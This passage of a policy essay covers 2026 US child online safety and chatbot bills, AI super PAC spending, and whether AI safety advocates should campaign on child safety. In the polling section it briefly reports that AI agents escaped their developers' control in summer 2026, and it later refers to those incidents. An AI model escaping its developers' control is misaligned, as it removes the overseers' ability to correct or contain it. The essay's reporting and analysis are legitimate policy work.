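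The House acted first, passing the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the bill would make platforms adopt "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and would require parental controls for services including AI chatbots. An earlier version had passed in committee on a party-line vote. To win Democratic support, the bill's Republican sponsor, Brett Guthrie, agreed to a change, negotiated by Democrat Frank Pallone, that would let states pass stricter laws.

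So the House protected children by giving up strong preemption, roughly the reverse of the White House's trade. But its bill left out KOSA's duty of care. Blackburn, Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal all opposed the bill. At a briefing by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the law professor Mary Graw Leary said the bill would shield social media companies from the lawsuits they were increasingly facing.

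Duball (2026) reports in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that Blackburn and Cruz took the package to the Oval Office on 20 July, but Trump did not endorse it. ParentsSOS, a group of bereaved parents, had asked the Senate Commerce Committee that month to take up KOSA unchanged, including its duty of care and its protections for state laws.

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA as a separate bill by voice vote, with parents in the room holding pictures of their dead children. It also approved three AI bills by voice vote: the CHATBOT Act, a study of AI toys, and Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban advertising to minors in chatbots. Markey's bill would also stop chatbots from using information a minor had shared more than 30 days earlier, unless a parent agreed to a longer period. A bill on age checks for pornography sites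 got a 15–13 majority but failed because too few senators were present.

None of this settled the dispute with the House. *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (Casper, 2026) quotes Blackburn calling the House version of KOSA "toothless" and saying the Senate would not accept it. KOSA had 75 co-sponsors by then. The Senate had passed it 91–3 in 2024, but it died in the House. Public reports since July show no agreement on the trade.

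### Public First Action's money

The two camps' interests also overlapped in the 2026 elections, though less closely. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with about $100 million to promote light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action to oppose it. The group has ties to three super PACs, one Republican, one Democratic and one bipartisan, and had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

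Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money to back candidates, but Anthropic (2026) says neither gift may be used to influence an election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns.

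Anthropic lists protecting children among its general reasons for the first gift, but not among the four priorities that follow: transparency about frontier models, a federal framework without weak preemption, export controls on chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Public First Action nevertheless began with children. Its first advertisement, which ran in Tennessee in February, supported Blackburn's KOSA and her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. This was an odd choice for a group that Anthropic was funding partly to resist preemption. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act was meant to write Trump's call for a national framework into law, and its full name ends with "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry". Perhaps the group judged that Blackburn's record in 2025 mattered more than her draft,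 or that the draft's safety testing outweighed its preemption. Either way, the advertisement promoted a politician who was soon negotiating the trade. Because it supported her bills, her race for governor is a poor test of whether it worked.

The group's Republican super PAC started with a different subject, backing Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom Axios describes as an advocate of keeping AI chips from foreign adversaries. Ricketts also sponsors the GUARD Act, though Axios does not mention this. In July, Public First Action launched a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

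Ricketts won, but his victory can't safely be credited to the AI advertisements. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn. Public First's most expensive campaign had little to do with companion chatbots. The group spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a Democrat and co-author of the RAISE Act, in a New York congressional primary, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most of the Republicans whom either network had backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

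### Husted and the November results

In July 2026 Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a bill to protect minors who use companion chatbots. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that three months later Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favours AI regulation, put a total of $2.5 million into advertisements against Husted and Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican.

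Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, but Tomorrow Together can have had very little effect on the result. Outside groups reported spending $127.5 million against Husted, according to Semblen's *Ohio Senate 2026* (2026), so even the whole $2.5 million would have been about 2 percent of that total. A Democratic group would probably have opposed any Republican in a race this close. Still, a Republican senator could fairly conclude that a chatbot bill had earned Husted little goodwill from campaigners for AI regulation.

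In June, some conservatives feared that Democrats would become the "pro-family" party on technology. Tech Oversight, a campaign group, wants Democrats to keep attacking technology companies. Its paper *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies advertised on holding these companies to account. It found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Some of the new advertisements were about protecting children, but most linked the companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption. One accused Ricketts, a sponsor of the GUARD Act, of supporting tax giveaways to Meta.

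*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) is also mostly about data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take over the committees in January 2027, so Hawley and Cruz will lose the chairmanships that let them set the agenda on chatbots. Any bill will still need Trump's signature.

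## Should AI safety advocates campaign on child safety?

AI safety advocates and child-safety groups defended state laws together because both depended on them. Campaigning for child safety itself would be a bigger step for AI safety advocates, and the case for it rests on four premises:

- Child safety moves people, Republicans included, whom talk of extinction does not.
- Their support carries over to rules on catastrophic risk.
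- Laws that protect children from chatbots also help to control frontier AI.
- AI safety advocates can run such a campaign honestly.

Protecting children is worth doing for its own sake. The premises matter because money and staff used for a child-safety campaign are unavailable for work on catastrophic risk.

### Does child safety move people whom talk of extinction does not?

Large majorities want politicians to protect children from AI. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports that 90 percent of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of the technology sector's growth, and that 78 percent of people in Britain want safety checks on AI products before children can use them. The article gives no sample sizes, exact wording or party split. It is also easy to say yes to such questions, since few people would rank an industry's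 growth above children's safety.

A message test from October 2025 gives a better comparison. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find which would make people act, for example by signing a petition. There were three messages each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers weighted the results by age, education and 2024 presidential vote, among other factors.

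Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and ranked last or second-to-last with most groups. The three messages about children had similar scores, so the subject seems to have mattered more than the wording. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. That may give child safety an advantage that the scores don't reflect.

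The method only ranks the messages, so it cannot show how many people any of them would persuade, and nobody had to sign a real petition. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes as a group of marketing veterans focused on AI safety. The results support the strategy they were recommending.

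The test is less helpful about Republicans. The paper calls children's safety a bipartisan concern, but the clearest partisan difference it reports is for messages about weapons of mass destruction, which worked mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those messages did only moderately well overall, but they offer a way to reach Republican voters on catastrophic risk directly, without relying on concern about child safety to carry over.

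Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers. But people care more about other things. When Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the suicide stories of late August 2025. Child safety got people's attention where general warnings had not, at least before AI agents began escaping their developers' control in the summer of 2026.

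Voters can apparently worry about more than one kind of AI risk at once. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Attention to one risk could still crowd out another among legislators, because they have time for only so many AI bills.

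### Does support carry over to catastrophic risk?

Hawley seems to be the best example of concern about child safety carrying over to other AI risks. On 29 September 2025, less than two weeks after he heard the parents testify, he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to join a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile states. The department would also have to draft a plan for permanent federal oversight.

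But Hawley was interested in frontier AI before the hearing. In September 2023, he and Blumenthal proposed that an independent body license companies developing the most advanced models. His distrust of large technology companies may well have led him to both views separately.

Campaign groups provide better evidence. In a letter to Senate leaders of 16 September 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), twenty organisations wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The Institute for Family Studies and Common Sense Media both signed. Both had also signed the letter against the moratorium in June 2025, which did not mention catastrophic risk. Child safety was a side issue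 in the 2026 letter, which mentions chatbot rules for children only near the end, among other measures it says deserve attention.

The signers pointed to whistleblowers and to that summer's incidents with AI agents, which might have persuaded child-safety groups without any joint campaign. But those incidents cannot explain *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out before them, in March. Its supporters include the Institute for Family Studies, Parents RISE! and the anti-bullying charity David's Legacy Foundation, as well as three groups that campaign on catastrophic risk, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. But The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. The National Parents Union, the Family Research Council and RAINN all support the GUARD Act but did not sign the September letter.

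Bereaved parents have joined wider fights over AI for their own reasons. In a letter opposing the 2025 moratorium, Megan Garcia wrote that it would let companies "develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (quoted in PBS, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Her argument applies to any AI product, but her examples were the sexual grooming of children and encouragement of suicide.

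More than a year after the hearing, Republican concern about chatbots had not produced a comparable group of Republicans in Congress supporting rules for frontier AI. Every Republican on the Judiciary Committee voted for the GUARD Act, which the committee approved 22–0. Of the three major proposals on frontier AI in early December 2026, two came from Democrats, and the third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, had one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The comparison is a little unfair, because voting for a bill in committee is a smaller commitment for a senator than sponsoring a new one, and the GUARD Act took six months to gather seven Republican sponsors.

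Tennessee is a closer test because a Republican bill there combined the two subjects. Senator Ken Yager's Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act would have required large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks and chatbot companies to publish plans for protecting children. Yager told a committee in March 2026 that the bill was "dear to my heart" because it protected children, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. On 7 April, after a call from the White House, he supported an amendment that deleted parts of the bill. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him saying that the bill now regulated "only chatbots" and no longer regulated companies just for being frontier developers.

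Accounts differ on how much he gave up. MultiState says the amendment removed the frontier rules, while StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) says the bill kept duties on catastrophic risk but defined that risk more narrowly. The state House passed its version 92–1 on 16 April, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). In Nebraska, another Republican's bill on the risks of frontier AI also became a chatbot bill after White House officials intervened.

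Both sponsors had been willing to regulate frontier AI, so the White House was the obstacle. But a Missouri Republican told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that its threat to withhold federal funds "makes me want to push back even harder". Putting child protection in the same bill did not keep the frontier rules intact. MultiState found that states were turning to companion chatbots as the safer subject, because Trump had promised in his order to spare child-safety laws.

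### Do the policies overlap?

Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares chatbots to children's car seats, which have to pass tests before parents can buy them. His organisation lobbied for an early version of a California bill, AB 1064, that would have required safety audits of AI products. Legislators weakened the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it might unintentionally ban minors from using the products altogether. Weiss told Transformer that a testing regime focused on finding what a product does wrong would benefit more than just children. According to the article, such testing could also help with the danger of AI-enabled weapons or loss of control if applied broadly.

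Child safety audits could establish some of what audits for catastrophic risk would need. The tests themselves would differ. To audit a chatbot for child safety, testers might pose as teenagers and look for sexual talk or encouragement of self-harm. To audit a model for catastrophic risk, they would check whether it can help make a pathogen or evade its overseers, and they would need access to models that the company uses only internally. Passing one audit would be almost no evidence that a model would pass the other. But both kinds of audit could rely on a legal duty to admit independent testers, a profession of trained auditors, and penalties for misleading them. Once this system existed for children's products, legislators could extend it to catastrophic risk.

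Sonia Livingstone, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, points out that adults are as vulnerable as children to flattery and persuasion. She prefers rules on how companies design their products, because these can also cover risks nobody has thought of yet.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wants federal rules on transparency and auditing for frontier AI companies, covering risks to children among other risks. He is glad that politicians take child safety seriously but worries about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways".

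State chatbot laws so far do little to establish oversight that would serve both child safety and AI safety. MLex reported in 2025 that none of that year's new chatbot laws required risk assessments or audits, although Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* says that California's requires audits. Eleven states had chatbot laws by June 2026. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes them as broadly similar, with rules on disclosure, safety and protections for minors.

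EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from a privacy group, takes a wider approach. It would protect adults as well as children and restrict the use of personal data to make chatbots manipulative. More than 70 organisations, including some child-safety groups, have endorsed it, according to Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*. But it is still a consumer protection law, and it does not appear to affect models that companies never release.

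### Would narrow child-safety laws do harm?

In *AI & Child Safety*, written soon after the Raines sued OpenAI, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a campaign for narrow child-safety laws could leave AI policy worse off. He first makes the familiar objection that teenagers get around age checks, then adds that those who do may end up on services with weaker safeguards.

His other two arguments matter more to AI safety advocates. He says age checks shift blame, because a company that has installed the required system can fault the child who evaded it, or the child's parents or school. The GUARD Act might allow this, because a company that had checked ages properly could argue that it was not reckless about a minor who got past the checks.

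Leicht also argues that narrow laws use up political attention. He thinks the deaths raise a question about everyone who relies on increasingly persuasive machines, and that a law covering only minors would hide that question without answering it. He would rather have legislators set the safety results they want and license private regulators to work out how companies should achieve them. He admits he does not know exactly what the final policy should be. He recommends private regulators mainly for near-term harms, so even this broader approach would leave much of the work on catastrophic risk to other laws.

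He predicted that AI companies would support narrow fixes to end the pressure for regulation. A year later, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that the technology industry had heavily influenced many state chatbot bills. Some had already become law and exempt most of the most popular chatbots.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* had found similar bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that spring. Except in Georgia, the bills exempted chatbots built into another service, which could free Google and Meta from the rules. The bills also limited lawsuits by victims, and some left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. Hawaii's bill applied certain duties only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Google backed the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and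 its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing.

Google did not answer questions about its part in writing them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had been consistent about what it wanted. He also objected that Hawaii's knowledge standard could push companies into intrusive age checks. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who opposed Hawaii's bill, shared Leicht's fear about attention. He said such laws would leave children unprotected while "legislators feel like they did their job".

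So Leicht was right that at least one large company would favour narrow laws, but he expected those laws to copy the companies' own age detection and parental controls. Google's preferred bills were narrow mainly in which chatbots they covered and who could sue. The industry is also divided on narrow laws. NetChoice opposed even the child-safety half of Tennessee's bill, arguing that it singled out chatbot companies and so fell outside the White House's exception. OpenAI has proposed an international institute for young people's AI safety, which fits Leicht's forecast. But OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) also states that responsibility should not fall mainly on parents or young people, whereas Leicht expected companies to push it onto them.

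At the federal level, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* recommends a new regulatory organisation for frontier AI but would leave chatbots to existing laws, amended where necessary. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that the company is helping to decide which harms count as AI problems. The proposal could tempt AI safety advocates because it offers a regulator for the risks they care about most, but it offers nothing comparable for the families.

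### Can the campaign be honest?

Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana began using Character.AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide in November 2023. Montoya went to legislators in Colorado because she wanted to spare other families. An AI safety advocate can honestly campaign on child safety both to protect children and out of fear of an AI catastrophe. But it would be dishonest to use Juliana's death to win attention for another cause while letting her mother believe that child safety was the goal. The difference would show if the two aims conflicted, for instance if Congress offered strict rules for frontier AI in return for weak protection for children.

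Some of the strategic writing comes close to treating the deaths as campaign material. Trippenbach and colleagues write that the idea of a chatbot drawing a child into suicide strikes "an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". They acknowledge that vivid cases such as Adam Raine's can make people overestimate how common these deaths are, but still recommend using such stories to raise concern about AI. They published this openly and evidently regard the harm as real. But a bereaved parent could reasonably object to this use of the deaths, and a campaign that relies on people overestimating a danger misleads them even if every story in it is true.

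The best-known accusations of hidden motives are about AI safety advocates in general. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump say that "doomers" promote regulation that would favour Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who are the AI safety movement's most influential donors.

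Anthropic replies that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the September letter, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, though he thinks many advocates are "too cozy" with them. The links are a good reason for groups to tell parents who funds them, but they do not show that anyone's concern for children is insincere.

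In a second essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warns that funders could discredit the public support that already exists. Politicians take letters and calls seriously as signs of what voters think. If they learn that AI safety donors organised a protest, they may dismiss spontaneous protests too. His example is the defeat of the moratorium, which he credits to opposition that senators believed was genuine. But AI safety groups had openly helped to organise that opposition, and it still succeeded. His warning applies better to a movement that donors create from nothing than to established groups signing a public letter.

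Leicht recommends separate organisations that each speak for people they represent. His model is Encode, which paired its work for young people with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Small groups with specific demands are harder for others to take over than a mass movement, and one group's mistakes do less damage to the rest. But he also sees an advantage in outsiders not identifying them as mainly AI safety groups, which could easily become concealment. A group can avoid that by stating all its aims. Gold (2026), in *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*, describes a group that lists preventing catastrophic risk among its top goals.

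Others prefer a broad movement. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix De Simone says PauseAI US accepts people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposed pause. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks AI safety advocates could learn from the variety of tactics in climate campaigning. Climate groups agree on the goal of limiting warming, though, and she is unsure whether people with such different concerns about AI could agree on a single goal. Child-safety groups and PauseAI would have to find a shared goal, since few parents who want safer chatbots are asking for a halt to AI development.

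Some writers on AI safety want the movement to stick to one cause. They argue that people who believe AI could kill everyone seem less serious when they campaign on other subjects, and that climate activists lost persuadable Republicans by taking up many left-wing causes. This objection is weaker for chatbots than for, say, housing, because the same companies often make the chatbots and the frontier models. How strong it remains depends on whether the child-safety laws also address catastrophic risk.

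Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, prefers to talk about extinction directly. He tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", and says they usually want to hear more. This approach avoids any doubt about motives, but the strangers' curiosity is weak evidence against a message test in which existential risk came last. Directness has not always put organisations off, though. Child-safety groups signed the September 2026 letter even though its second paragraph raised existential risk.
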